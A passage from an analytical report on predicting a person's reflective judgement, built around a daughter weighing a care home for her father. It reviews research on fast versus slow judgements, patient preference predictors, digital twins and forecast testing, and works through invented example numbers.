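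A builder could adapt the method by showing the daughter forty invented families who differ in the parent's falls, wishes, money and distance from the nearest child, and asking her to choose for each one. The model would then predict what she would choose for a family like her own. But her quick choices would be first answers, so the builder would still have to correct them for the errors described in the previous section. If she once promised her father that she would never put him in a home, a weighted sum would also predict that she would break that promise once the risk of falling was high enough, when she might still keep it.

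### Predicting slow answers from fast ones

When considered judgements take much longer to collect than first answers, a builder can collect many first answers and a few considered judgements, and learn how they relate. Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues at Oxford University and the research organisation Ought tried this before today's language models existed, in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (2018). They called the two kinds fast and slow judgements. They pointed out that checking one video lecture for errors might take five hours, which makes it impractical to collect millions of such checks, but a viewer can give an impression after 30 seconds.

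They collected about 25,000 judgements from more than 800 people on two tasks. In the Fermi task, people estimated, without looking anything up, whether one quantity was smaller than another, for example whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg. In the Politifact task, they judged whether a politician's statement was true and could search the web. Everyone answered with a probability from 0 to 1. In the Fermi task, people had 15 seconds for a fast answer, 60 more to revise it and another 180 for the slow answer. In the Politifact task, the three periods were 30, 90 and 360 seconds.

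The algorithms had to predict a given person's slow answer to a question. Evans and colleagues scored them by mean squared error, the average of (slow answer − prediction)². They also trained the algorithms with 97% of the slow answers removed, to imitate the situation of a builder who can collect only a few. The table shows some of their results. Lower scores are better.

| Method | Politifact | Fermi |
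|---|---|---|
| Always predict 50% | 0.137 | 0.138 |
| Regression on everyone's answers to the question | 0.123 | 0.098 |
| The same regression with 97% of slow answers removed | 0.127 | 0.114 |
| Neural network that learns about each person and question | 0.130 | 0.136 |
| Predict the correct answer with full confidence | 0.242 | 0.216 |

The regression beat the constant guess of 50%, and on the Fermi task it kept much of its advantage when almost all the slow answers were missing. Fast answers therefore did help predict slow ones, but the predictions were still poor. An error of 0.098 corresponds to a typical miss of about 31 points on a scale from 0 to 100, which would be of little use to the daughter. Her advisor's task is easier in one respect, because it has her fast answer of 70, while the algorithms did not have the person's own fast answer for most test questions.

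The last row of the table shows that predicting the truth with full confidence was worse than always predicting 50%, because people hedge and make mistakes even after several minutes. Similarly, an advisor that worked out perfectly what the daughter ought to do could still be bad at predicting what she would judge.

Evans and colleagues concluded that their dataset had three serious faults. First, slow answers differed less from fast ones than they had hoped, so there was little change to predict. In *Predicting Slow Judgment*, slides on an earlier pilot with different time limits, Evans reports that people moved across 50% between successive Politifact answers only 12%, 11% and then 5% of the time. An algorithm could do well on such data by predicting that nobody changes their mind, but it would miss the cases for which someone would want an advisor.

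The second fault was that the researchers couldn't separate differences between people from noise. Half of the participants answered five questions or fewer on each task, and the best two-thirds may not have differed in accuracy. The regression, one of the two best methods, didn't take into account who was answering, so it made the same prediction for everyone and could not have been a model of the daughter in particular. The third fault was that the algorithms couldn't use the questions' content. Each task had fewer than 2,500 questions, and the language models the researchers tried overfitted, meaning that they learned chance patterns in the small dataset.

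Language models trained on much of the internet make the third fault far easier to fix, but fixing the other two depends on the experiment. Evans and colleagues recommended tasks that need more thought, many more answers per person, and questions that call for a richer response than a probability of true or false. A three-day decision scored from 0 to 100 needs more thought and allows a richer response. But collecting many answers per person would take a very long time, because each of the daughter's slow answers would take a weekend.

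### Asking for reasons first

Asking the daughter why she scored the move at 70 is much cheaper than waiting for her to spend ten more weekends reflecting. In Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, a language model talks to a person about her values and the transcript becomes the model of her. The procedure has five steps:

1. The system sorts a large pool of example situations into groups of similar ones and picks a typical example from each group.
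2. The person judges each example and explains why.
3. The language model suggests which features she seems to be using and names others that she could consider. She replies to both, and if her view has changed, she goes through the examples again.
4. The system computes its uncertainty about further examples as U = 1 − |p₁ − p₀|, where p₁ and p₀ are the probabilities it gives to her two possible verdicts. It then asks her about the example with the highest U.
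5. The language model receives the whole conversation and predicts her verdict on each new example.

In the first study, 21 participants judged whether a character in a simple apple-picking game behaved respectfully towards the others. The conversation took about 16 minutes, and each person then labelled 50 scenes. The system predicted the labels with 68% balanced accuracy, where guessing scores 50%. A comparison system that collected judgements and explanations without the reflective dialogue scored 59%. In the second study, 9 participants decided whom a self-driving car should endanger in an unavoidable accident. The system scored 65% and the comparison system scored 53%.

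These small studies of university participants used GPT-3.5, which was already an old language model at the time. The results against ordinary machine learning were mixed. In the apple game, a small neural network trained on 30 of a person's own labels reached only 59%, below the dialogue system, which used four examples and a conversation. In the car study, the same kind of network reached 79%, well above the dialogue system. People also agreed with each other more about the car, and a network trained on everyone's labels reached 77%. A builder can therefore learn more about the daughter from other people when the question is one on which people differ less.

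The dialogue can also change the person it is meant to describe. Several participants told interviewers that the system's suggestions had led them to revise their idea of respect. Blair and colleagues count this as a benefit, and it may be one for someone who wants to think more clearly. But participants labelled the scenes after the dialogue had influenced them, and only the dialogue system had a record of that influence. Some of its 9-point advantage may therefore come from the influence rather than from a better understanding of what people thought beforehand.

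The daughter may never have thought about whether it matters that her father is alone at night. If a question from the language model brings it up, it could be her main reason by Monday. The builder could make the dialogue part of the reflection procedure, so that everyone whose results inform the forecast goes through it. Otherwise, the builder should record the 70 before the conversation begins and compare people who had the dialogue with people who didn't. Even then, the labels in these studies came after 15 minutes of conversation, so they are closer to first answers than to judgements after three days.

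### A language model of the person

Years of emails and messages contain far more information about a person than a short interview, and the person doesn't have to do extra work to produce them. Medical ethicists have debated the use of this data in the most detail, because some patients can no longer answer questions.

*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes a 26-year-old woman, S, who has been in a vegetative state for the six months since her heart stopped. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want doctors to keep feeding her through a tube. Relatives in this position are supposed to choose as the patient would, but a review cited in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) found that they misjudged patients'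 wishes in about a third of hypothetical cases.

Annette Rid and David Wendler had earlier proposed a Patient Preference Predictor, which would use surveys of the public to infer a patient's wishes from traits such as age, sex and religion. Critics objected that the choices of other young women are the wrong reason to withdraw S's treatment. Earp and colleagues responded with a personalised version, the P4. Its inputs could include S's emails, blog posts, medical records and purchases, and her answers to any questionnaires or choice experiments she completed while she was well. Her relatives could fill some of the gaps by answering questions about her.

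The P4 would be a digital twin, a language model that answers as the person would. To make one, a developer fine-tunes a general model, which means continuing its training on S's texts until its output resembles hers. The developer can give her medical records more influence than her shopping records by training on them more times. The P4 would then estimate which treatment S would want, how she would want others to decide for her, and how sure she would be. Nobody had built or tested a P4 when Earp and colleagues proposed it. They warned that a language model can sound confident whether or not the data support what it says.

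In *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (May 2026), Marchegiani argued that the design fails whatever the data contain. Her example is Alice, who is unconscious after a car crash and would be paralysed for life if she survived. If Alice had messaged a close friend a month earlier that she could imagine nothing worse than paralysis, her relatives should read that message. A P4 trained on it would give the same answer but leave out when she wrote it, to whom and in what tone. If Alice had never written anything relevant, the P4 would still answer, using patterns from its general training, and her relatives could not tell that the answer had nothing to do with her.

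The problem is worse when the evidence about a person conflicts. Suppose Alice belonged for most of her life to a church that forbids withdrawing life support. She recently told a friend that she has doubts, but she still repeats the old view to her family. A model trained on all of this will tend to reproduce whatever she wrote most often. Extra training on the important texts doesn't help, because both views appear in private conversations from the same period. Marchegiani would replace the P4 with a search tool that finds Alice's relevant statements and shows them word for word, with dates and sources, sorted into those for and against treatment.

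A month before her paper appeared, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, answered earlier critics who had raised some of the same points. They treat the influence of general training data as a technical problem because developers can adjust how strongly fine-tuning changes a model. Only experiments, they say, will show how well this works. They also cite a prototype that uses somewhat different methods from the P4, whose developers reported accuracy of up to 70.6% and described this as equal to or better than typical estimates of relatives' accuracy. They answer the demand for certainty by saying that relatives can't offer it either.

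Marchegiani is right that a fine-tuned model is a poor guide for life-and-death decisions because it can't show where its answer came from, and her proposal to search for the original messages is an obvious improvement. But her dilemma leaves out cases where no single message settles the question and fifty of them each provide a little evidence. Her search tool would give those fifty messages to the relatives, even though the reason for building a predictor was that relatives have difficulty judging what the patient would want. A system could retrieve the dated messages and then estimate what they imply together.

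Only half of the dilemma applies to the daughter. She has never spent three days reflecting on this question, so none of her messages contains the result, and searching them couldn't replace a prediction. But if the model knows little about her, it may fill the gaps with what people generally think about care homes and present the result in her own turns of phrase. The builder should have it write in a neutral style and list the messages it used, so that she can point out, for example, that she wrote one of them the week her mother died.

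Patients like S and Alice can't correct a mistaken prediction. Funer and Hempeler argue that even an accurate prediction should carry less weight than a wish the patient deliberately expressed, because writing an advance directive is a decision and a prediction is only evidence. By the same reasoning, the daughter's own score on Monday should take priority over any prediction of it.

### One estimate worked through

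The following numbers are invented. The builder has taken several hundred people through the three-day procedure as they decided about a parent's care. Among those who were like the daughter and gave first answers near 70, scores fell by 12 points on average. The daughter has been through the procedure on four earlier questions, such as whether to cut her hours at work, and her score fell by 4 points on average.

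The builder gives a weight of 0.6 to the group's shift and 0.4 to hers:

predicted shift = 0.6 × (−12) + 0.4 × (−4) = −7.2 − 1.6 = −8.8

predicted judgement = 70 − 8.8 = 61.2, or about 61

The weights come from the data. Four questions are too few to establish how the daughter usually changes, so the builder moves her average towards the group's, by an amount that depends on how unreliable it is. Statisticians call this shrinkage. The weight on her own average is

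w = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)

where τ is how much people's typical shifts differ from one another, σ is how much one person's shifts vary from question to question, and n is the number of questions she has completed. Both τ and σ are standard deviations. If τ is 6 points, σ is 15 and n is 4, then w = 36 / (36 + 56.25) ≈ 0.39, which the builder rounds to 0.4. The group gets the rest. With only one past question, her own average would get a weight of about 0.14, and with twelve it would get about 0.66. The builder can check the formula by trying different weights on earlier participants and seeing which would have predicted their final scores best.

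The same figures give an 80% range of about 41 to 81 around the estimate of 61. The range is wide because a person's shifts vary a lot between questions. She will probably still favour the move, with roughly a one in four chance of ending up below 50, so on this evidence alone the advisor shouldn't tell her that she is likely to change sides.

The forecast of 45 at the start of the report depends on information that the dialogue could supply. She might mention that she can't afford help at night and that she hasn't asked her father about the move since the spring. In the group, people who didn't know about affordable night care moved 12 points further down than average, and people who had not yet talked to the parent moved another 4. Subtracting these 16 points from 61 gives 45. If these two facts also explain a little under half of the remaining variance, the 80% range narrows to 30–60.

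The arithmetic can still mislead if the group includes people whose first answers were far from 70, because people who start at 20 have more room to move up, and because an unusually high or low first answer is often partly noise and would drift back anyway. The average may also hide a split like the one that the order of the arguments can cause. For example, half of the group could have fallen by 40 points while the other half rose by 16. Evans and colleagues saw this kind of movement when people who first answered 50% became more confident, some in one direction and some in the other. The daughter's earlier shifts are comparable only if the builder worded every question so that a high score meant support for a change.

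### Consent, custody and deletion

The estimate of 61 needs nine numbers from the daughter: her first and final scores on four questions, and tonight's 70. A model built from her messages needs private information about her and other people, including her father's complaints about his bladder and what her brother said about the inheritance. She can agree to share her own words, but the other people haven't agreed to share theirs. Using only her side of each conversation would protect them better but remove much of the meaning, since an answer like "No, never" is useless without the question.

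Earp and colleagues think that people should choose in advance which sources a P4 may use and be able to exclude some, such as social media posts from more than ten years ago. For patients who never gave consent, they list several options, from asking a relative to not building the model, but don't choose between them. The builder of the daughter's advisor can avoid this problem by asking her about each source. Consent matters more with the search tool that Marchegiani proposes, because it displays messages word for word and could reveal an affair or an illness to whoever is reading. She suggests that an impartial person bound by confidentiality could review the results first. The daughter could review them herself if nobody else sees the screen.

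The model could run on the daughter's own computer, on a company's servers or within a public service. In their 2026 defence, Earp and colleagues point out that developers can adapt capable open models to run locally, so her data need not go to anyone else. The group results can be sent to her computer, which needs only the averages and standard deviations. Where the model runs matters even if the messages stay secret, because a system that predicts how her view will change may also predict which argument would change it. Both the care home's sales staff and her brother would find that useful.

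How a builder can delete a person's data depends on how the system uses it. If the system retrieves messages from an index, the builder can remove one and later forecasts won't use it. Fine-tuning spreads each text across the model's parameters, and Marchegiani notes that there is currently no reliable way to trace an output back to a particular text. Deleting an email from the training data doesn't remove its influence on the model, so the builder has to discard the personal model or retrain it without that email. The builder also needs to delete copies of old forecasts, since "she would probably score the move at 45" is itself private information about her.

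The builder will also want to keep her first and final scores, because they improve the forecast for the next person with an ageing parent. The builder should ask her permission for this separately and let her use the advisor even if she refuses. Before she decides, the builder should tell her that scores can't be removed once they have been merged into a published average.

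## Testing whether the prediction is right

Suppose the daughter finishes the three days and scores the move at 52. The forecast of 45 was only 7 points off, and her answer falls within the predicted range of 30 to 60. But the advisor also expected her to cross the midpoint, and she stayed on the side where she started. We can learn very little from one person's result about whether the advisor works. To test it, a builder has to make forecasts for several hundred new people, take each of them through the procedure, and check whether simpler forecasts would have done as well.

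### The protocol

Every participant faces a real decision of the same kind, and the builder follows the same steps for each:

1. At 6 p.m. on Friday, the participant enters her first answer. After that, the system receives no new information about her.
2. The system predicts her final score, with a range and a probability that she will cross the midpoint. A third party stores the prediction with the time and date.
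3. She goes through the reflection procedure as the builder specified it. Neither she nor the critic sees the prediction, which might otherwise come true partly because they knew of it.
4. At 6 p.m. on Monday, she enters her final score and explains any change.
5. The third party opens the prediction, and the builder compares the two.

A critic who knew that the prediction was 45 might keep arguing until the daughter reached that number. If a language model plays the critic, the builder has to keep the prediction out of its instructions.

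Before the first weekend starts, the builder also needs rules for awkward cases, such as a final score of exactly 50 and, most awkward of all, people who drop out. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* reports that only 29 of the 82 recruits in its larger experiment answered everything, though ten short online sessions demand less than a weekend with a critic. The people who drop out may be the ones who find the decision hardest. The builder can at least check whether the system had predicted bigger changes for them than for the people who finished.

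Answering the same questions twice is enough to make some people change their scores. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) studied two large online deliberative polls, events at which people read a balanced briefing, discuss it in small groups and put questions to experts. The organisers randomly assigned some people to a control group that only filled in the two surveys, and the opinions in that group still moved closer together between the first survey and the second.

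The builder needs a randomly chosen retest group whose members answer on Friday and again on Monday, with no briefing or critic in between. If 20% of the people who reflect cross the midpoint and 12% of the retest group do too, the procedure accounts for only about 8 of the 20 percentage points.

The timing of the final question also matters, because a prediction could be right about a person's opinion at one point and wrong at another. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) describes an experiment that measured opinions before reflection, after it, and again after a group discussion. People who reflected with an AI guide reconsidered more during reflection than the two comparison groups did. But by the end of the discussion, average movement since the start was almost the same in all three groups, at 0.73 with the guide and 0.76 and 0.79 without it.

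### Forecasts the advisor has to beat

The simplest rival forecast is that the daughter will repeat her first answer of 70. Another applies the average change among similar people, a fall of 12 points in the previous section's invented figures, which gives 58. A third could come from a relative, such as her brother, who thinks she will see sense and guesses 75.

If she finishes at 52, copying misses by 18 points, her brother by 23, the group average by 6 and the advisor by 7. The advisor gained nothing here from asking her about night care and her talks with her father, since the group average came closer. Only the average miss over many people can show whether such personal details help.

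Relatives often predict poorly, so a system that does better than them may still be inaccurate. They make the errors about end-of-life treatment mentioned earlier, and *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (Wilkinson, Savulescu and Earp, 2026) cites a study in which they correctly identified whether a patient would want to take part in research only a little over half the time, which is hardly better than chance. The brother's task is probably harder, because he has to guess what his sister will think after a weekend of argument, while those relatives were guessing what the patient wanted.

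On Friday, the builder can also ask the daughter where she expects to end up. If her guess is as accurate as the advisor's, she doesn't need the advisor for this. Being asked might make her defend her guess later, so the builder should ask only half of the participants.

### One hundred yes-or-no questions

In a hypothetical example, people reflect on 100 yes-or-no questions, keep their first answer on 80 and change it on 20. A forecaster who copies every first answer gets 80 right while knowing nothing else about the people.

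A predictor might correctly predict 10 of the 20 changes but also predict 8 that don't happen. It would score 82, from those 10 changes and the 72 answers it correctly predicted would stay the same. The table compares it with two other possible predictors.

| Forecaster | Changes caught, out of 20 | False announcements | Right overall, out of 100 | Announced changes that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
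| Copies the first answer | 0 | 0 | 80 | None announced |
| The predictor above | 10 | 8 | 82 | 10 of 18 (56%) |
| A cautious predictor | 3 | 0 | 83 | 3 of 3 (100%) |
| An eager predictor | 16 | 20 | 76 | 16 of 36 (44%) |

The predictor's lead of 2 points over copying could easily be luck. The two methods disagree on 18 questions, and the predictor is right on 10 of them. Eighteen coin tosses would split at least that unevenly about 81% of the time. At the same rates, the builder would need roughly 1,700 questions for the lead to be statistically significant by the usual standard.

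The predictor was much better than chance at picking out the answers that changed. It announced 18 changes and was right about 10 of them, or 56%. Only 20% of all answers changed, so 18 random announcements would have been right about three or four times. The overall score barely reflects this ability.

The overall score also ranks the cautious predictor first and the eager predictor below copying, even though the cautious one catches only 3 of the 20 changes and the eager one catches 16. Someone who wants to know which of her dozens of decisions to reconsider might reasonably prefer the eager predictor. A builder should therefore report change cases separately, giving the share of actual changes that were predicted and the share of predicted changes that were right, alongside the overall rate of change.

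The builder should also report how far off the wrong predictions were on the daughter's scale. If she finished at 49, an advisor that predicted 51 would have missed the change but been off by only two points.

### Scoring probabilities

The system can give a probability of change, which is more informative than just announcing that a change will happen. Better forecasts have a lower Brier score, which is the average of (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability of a change and y is 1 if the change happens and 0 if it doesn't.

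In the example, copying amounts to forecasting a 0% chance of change on every question, and its Brier score is 0.20. The predictor that scored 82 has a Brier score of 0.18 if it makes every prediction with complete certainty. Forecasting a 20% chance of change on every question beats both, with a score of 0.16, without identifying a single change. The predictor does best if its probabilities reflect its uncertainty. If it gives 56% to the 18 questions on which it expects a change and 12% to the other 82, its score falls to 0.132.

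Forecasters often convert this into a skill score:

skill = 1 − (Brier score of the forecast / Brier score of a reference forecast)

With the constant 20% as the reference, the predictor's skill is 1 − 0.132/0.16, or about 0.17. A skill of 0 means the forecast is no better than the reference, and a negative skill means it is worse.

The builder should also check calibration. A system is well calibrated if changes happen about 56% of the time when it gives them a 56% chance, and about 12% of the time when it gives them 12%. Calibration alone isn't enough, because if 20% of people change overall, a system that forecasts 20% for everyone is perfectly calibrated but can't show who is more likely to change.

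Similarly, an 80% range should contain the final score for about 80% of people like the daughter. In a test with 100 participants, 72 to 88 scores inside their ranges would be consistent with well-calibrated ranges. But a system could achieve that by giving everyone a range from 5 to 95, so the builder also has to report how wide the ranges are. If the errors follow a normal curve, the daughter's range of 30 to 60 implies about a two in three chance of finishing below 50. Her final score of 52 would then be on the less likely side of 50, but still fairly ordinary.

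### How often people agree with themselves

No system can perfectly predict a person's answers if she answers the same question differently on different days for no particular reason. The kidney experiments show roughly how much people vary. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, participants gave their own most frequent answer about 99% of the time when nearly everyone agreed on which patient should get the kidney. On the three controversial pairs in the larger experiment, they did so 86 to 88% of the time. Only 5 of the 52 people analysed gave the same answer every time on every repeated pair. In the later and larger study, *Moral Change or Noise?*, the average rate of switching was about 6% to 20%, depending on the pair.

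Suppose a person gives her usual answer 86% of the time, independently on each occasion. A system that always predicts her usual answer will be right 86% of the time, and no system can do better. But two of her answers will agree only 0.86² + 0.14² ≈ 76% of the time. Researchers often divide a system's accuracy by this retest agreement and report the result as a share of what is possible, which would give the best possible system here a score of 113%.

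The same person's answers differ between two occasions about 24% of the time. In the 100-question example, 20 answers changed. If those questions were as unstable as the controversial kidney pairs, asking twice with no reflection in between could have produced that many changes. Without a retest group to measure this, a builder might be training the system to predict noise.

These participants were making quick choices about imaginary patients, and the researchers shuffled the order so that people wouldn't recognise the repeats. The daughter will remember on Monday that she said 70, which should make her more consistent but also makes her consistency hard to measure. The builder can't send her through the same weekend twice, and if she answers again on Tuesday she may just repeat Monday's score. The ceiling estimated this way will probably be too high, but it is still useful. If Tuesday's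 scores typically differ from Monday's by 10 points, each score contains about 7 points of noise (10/√2), and a builder shouldn't expect any forecast's typical error to be smaller than that.

People change their answers most when a decision is close. In the larger kidney experiment, they took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice, and their answers were less stable when their own weights made the two patients nearly equal. Carelessness doesn't explain this well, because hurried answers were no less stable than slow ones.

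People with unstable judgements are also harder to predict. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, neural networks trained on one person's choices had error rates about 16 points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable. The least stable group's errors also tended to rise with time since training. An average over everyone would hide this, so the builder should give separate results for people whose first answers lie near 50.

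Some of this instability may come from learning. A participant who relies on fewer features by the fifth session might have worked out what she cares about, or she might be tired. The researchers could not tell which from her choices, so they call for data on people's reasons. The explanation the daughter writes on Monday provides such data, though people don't always know why they changed their minds.

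### Predicting what people think now

Most published tests of personal prediction measure how well a model predicts a person's present answer. An advisor doesn't need that prediction, because the daughter has already entered her 70. But the tests do show how much a model's predictions improve when it has a lot of information about someone.

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran the largest of these tests. They made a "digital twin" of each person by giving a language model that person's answers to more than 500 questions about personality, money, reasoning and politics. Then they invited the same people to join 19 new studies and compared each person's answers with the twin's on 164 outcomes. To measure accuracy, they divided the average miss by the length of the scale and subtracted the result from 1, so an accuracy of 0.75 means an average miss of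 25 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

| What the model had | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Fourteen demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The full twin was not significantly more accurate than a model that had only demographic facts. It did better on correlation, which measures whether people who gave higher answers to a question also had twins that gave higher answers, but its correlation of 0.197 is weak. A twin of the daughter might give a sensible score for a woman of her age and income and still fail to distinguish her from her neighbour.

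Two earlier studies seemed more encouraging. One built twins of over 1,000 people from two-hour interviews, and the other built the twins that Peng and colleagues later tested. They reported that the twins matched people's answers 85% and 88% as well as people matched their own answers when retested. Such ratios overstate how well a model predicts individuals when most people give similar answers. In the table above, the model with no personal information is 98% as accurate as the full twin.

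Organising the data better makes predictions slightly more accurate. Ye, Deng and Candogan (2026), in *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins*, had a model rewrite each of 100 people's survey answers as a profile of their background, way of deciding and values. Two small models predicted more accurately from the profiles than from the raw answers, by 1.27 and 1.19 percentage points. Most of the gain came from the part about values, and the gain was mainly in questions about prices.

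Personal information helped even less in predicting which of two chatbot responses someone would prefer. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, used PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,396 people said what they wanted from an AI system and then rated its responses in several conversations. A model that used the same weights for everyone correctly predicted the preferred response in 65.8% of pairs. The most useful personal information, people's written comments on their other conversations, raised this by 0.13 percentage points. People's general statements about what mattered to them did not detectably improve the predictions, and demographic facts made them worse. A better model of people in general, which used no personal information, added 1.11 points.

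Chen and colleagues found stable differences between people, especially in how much they liked long responses. But a typical participant had only six conversations, too few to measure her own preferences well. When the researchers estimated a person's weights separately from each half of her conversations, the two estimates were almost unrelated. Simulations with real differences built in gave similarly low correlations, so the researchers don't conclude that everyone wants the same thing.

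The daughter has completed four earlier weekends, so her advisor has the same problem. Her decision about her father may well depend more on her own history than a preference for long responses does. Personal weights also slightly improved predictions of how high people's ratings would be. Still, the PRISM result suggests that a builder with limited money should spend it first on taking more people through the procedure.

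### Predicting how people revise their views

A builder could try to skip the weekend by asking a language model to play the daughter, read the briefing and report a new score. *Before You Poll with LLMs* (Wali and Tayyab, 2026) tested a group version of this idea using data from America in One Room, a 2019 event where 526 American voters received balanced briefings and deliberated about policy. Wali and Tayyab had five language models play people who matched the participants on 13 demographic characteristics. The models answered 72 questions or a sample of them, read the briefing and answered again.

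The models did worst on statements about the opposing party, such as whether its supporters were thinking clearly. Real voters became 0.21 points less hostile on a scale from 0 to 10, while GPT-5.1's simulated voters became 0.50 points more hostile. The voters simulated by Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.3 became between 1.04 and 1.42 points less hostile, five to seven times the change in real voters. DeepSeek V3's simulated voters hardly changed.

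The researchers then replaced the briefing with encyclopedia articles on pasta, gardening and chess. The voters simulated by GPT-5.1 and Gemini softened by 0.75 points, more than three times as much as real people did after reading about the issues. Some of the movement in these simulations evidently has nothing to do with the arguments. Detecting it requires a comparison like this one, which is the equivalent of a retest group.

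The study compares average shifts, so it doesn't test whether a model can predict what one person will conclude. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the models, because the real voters talked to each other as well as reading. Newer models may do better, and an advisor would have the daughter's first answer and much more than 13 facts about her. If a model always exaggerates shifts, a builder could scale down its predictions to fit real results, but scaling can't fix a model that predicts shifts in the wrong direction on some questions and the right direction on others.

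Simulating the conversation with the critic would raise further problems. *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) reviews 1,980 simulated discussions, each among five language-model agents, on 12 topics from real citizens' assemblies. The agents were as polite as people and gave reasons as well as people do, but they started with only about a third of the variety of views of human groups. Discussion then pushed the agents' views further apart, whereas Flechtner reports that human groups usually move closer together. Giving the agents different personas did not reproduce the human pattern.

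In the polls that Goyal and colleagues studied, however, people's opinions converged on some questions and spread out on others. Their more useful finding for an advisor came from ranking participants from most opposed to most supportive before and after deliberation. The order changed more among people who deliberated than among the controls on 97% of the questions in one poll and 93% in the other.

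A forecast that subtracts 12 points from everyone's first answer keeps people in the same order, so it can't predict this reshuffling. Deliberation evidently affects people differently, so a personal forecast could be more accurate than the group average. Nobody has shown how much of the reshuffling a model could have predicted.

### Tests on individuals after they reflect

A few studies ask models to predict how a particular person's view will change, but the participants reflect only briefly. The closest recent example is *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026), in which participants gave their stance on a topic, read three social media comments and gave their stance again. When given each person's real initial stance, some models closely reproduced the overall spread of final stances. But if few people changed their stance much, copying the initial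 stances would have come close too.

The models' ranking of which comments were convincing was largely unrelated to the human ranking. Demographic and personality traits had little effect on the changes that real people made, but agreeableness predicted changes in the simulations by Claude Opus 4.6, and ethnicity predicted them in those by GPT-5.2. A model that relies on agreeableness might expect the daughter to give way to the critic because her messages are friendly.

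In *Change My View?*, Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia (2026) tested forecasts on an online forum where people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a badge to anyone who changes their mind. Two Llama models read part of each discussion and estimated the chance that the original poster would award a badge. The larger model's Brier score was 0.312, with a skill of −0.35. After the researchers rescaled its probabilities using a small amount of data, the score improved to 0.238 and the skill to −0.03, which was still slightly worse than giving every discussion the same average chance.

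These were fairly small, older models, and a badge is a crude measure, since a poster may shift a little without awarding one. The study also shows why a builder should keep the critic's way of talking constant. Posters changed their minds more often after replies that conceded a point or showed empathy, and less often after replies that challenged their assumptions. The forum data can't show that the tone caused the difference, but two daughters with the same views might reach different judgements because one had a gentler critic.

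Other experiments use similarly short exercises. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compares how people and models respond to single arguments. *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026) lets 341 digital twins revise a belief after seeing what others believed, as their human counterparts could.

| Study | What the models had to match | One person or a group | What happened before the answer |
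|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Answers to new survey questions | One person | No reflection |
| Ye and colleagues | Answers to held-back survey questions | One person | No reflection |
| Chen and colleagues | Preferences between chatbot responses | One person | No reflection |
| Wali and Tayyab | Average change in opinion | Group | A briefing and deliberation |
| Flechtner | Patterns of group deliberation | Group | A citizens' assembly |
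| *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* | Final stance | One person | Three comments |
| Freeborn and colleagues | A publicly acknowledged change of mind | One person | An online discussion |

The 2018 experiment by Evans and colleagues also tested individuals, but they took only minutes to give their slow answers. There appears to be no published study in which researchers stored predictions of each person's judgement, had those people reflect for days on a decision of their own, and then compared the predictions with the judgements they reached.

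Wilkinson and colleagues discuss a related system that predicts how patients will later feel about a treatment. They suggest that researchers could first test it where less is at stake, for example on reactions to exam results or job applications. The builder of the daughter's advisor could likewise start with people who are deciding whether to get a dog or cut their working hours. Success there would be encouraging but might not carry over to the daughter's case, because people may change their minds about a dog for reasons that have little in common with guilt about a parent.

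With 300 people in the reflection group and the rates from the 100-question example, about 60 would change sides. The builder could then estimate the share of changes that the system catches to within about 13 percentage points. The work is easier when many people face the same choice at once, such as when one council offers families places in the same care homes, because one briefing can serve most of them.

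## Measuring how the prediction changes the person's judgement

In the tests just described, nobody saw the forecast until Monday evening. In ordinary use the daughter will read it on Friday, and reading it may change the judgement that it forecasts. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that the builder skips the dialogue and shows her the cruder estimate of 61, when three days of reflection without it would have brought her to 41. The estimate is 20 points too high. If she moves four-tenths of the way towards it, she finishes at

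41 + 0.4 × (61 − 41) = 49

and the advisor seems to have missed by only 12 points. Its apparent error has fallen by 40%, though the system has learned nothing new about her.

More generally, if she would reach y unaided but sees the forecast f, she finishes at y + k(f − y), where k is the pull. The apparent error is the true error multiplied by 1 − k. If k is 0, the forecast has no effect, and if k is negative, she moves away from it. If k is 1, she copies the forecast, so every forecast comes true, much as every answer was a fixed point for the daughter who copied the function J. With a pull of 0.5 she would finish at 51, and the advisor's prediction that she would still favour the move would be self-fulfilling, meaning that it came true partly because she heard it.

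Moving towards a forecast can be reasonable. If the advisor had predicted hundreds of other people well, the 61 would be some evidence of the score she would reach on reflection. But the specified target is the score she would reach without seeing the forecast, so even if she had good reasons for moving, her score of 49 can't be used to judge the forecast's accuracy.

### Why a forecast might move her

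The most familiar reason a prediction might change a person's judgement is anchoring, the tendency of judgements to move towards a number the person has just seen. Bauer and Gill (2023), in *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, describe two main explanations. People may start from the number and adjust too little, or they may consider whether the number could be right and remember mostly things that fit it. For example, the daughter might think first of the two falls after reading 61, but of her father at his kitchen window after reading 30. The second process can operate even when the number carries no information, so her judgement could move towards the prediction even if she distrusts the advisor.

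She might also take the forecast as evidence about herself. If it predicts a score of 61 after three days of thought, she may start to see herself as a daughter who can bring herself to do this.

A forecast can also give someone an excuse to act without reflecting. People who want to do something selfish but would feel guilty about it often look for an ambiguity that excuses them. Economists call this moral wiggle room. If the daughter reads that she would still favour the move after careful reflection, she may feel free to sign the papers without reflecting or spending the hour with her father.

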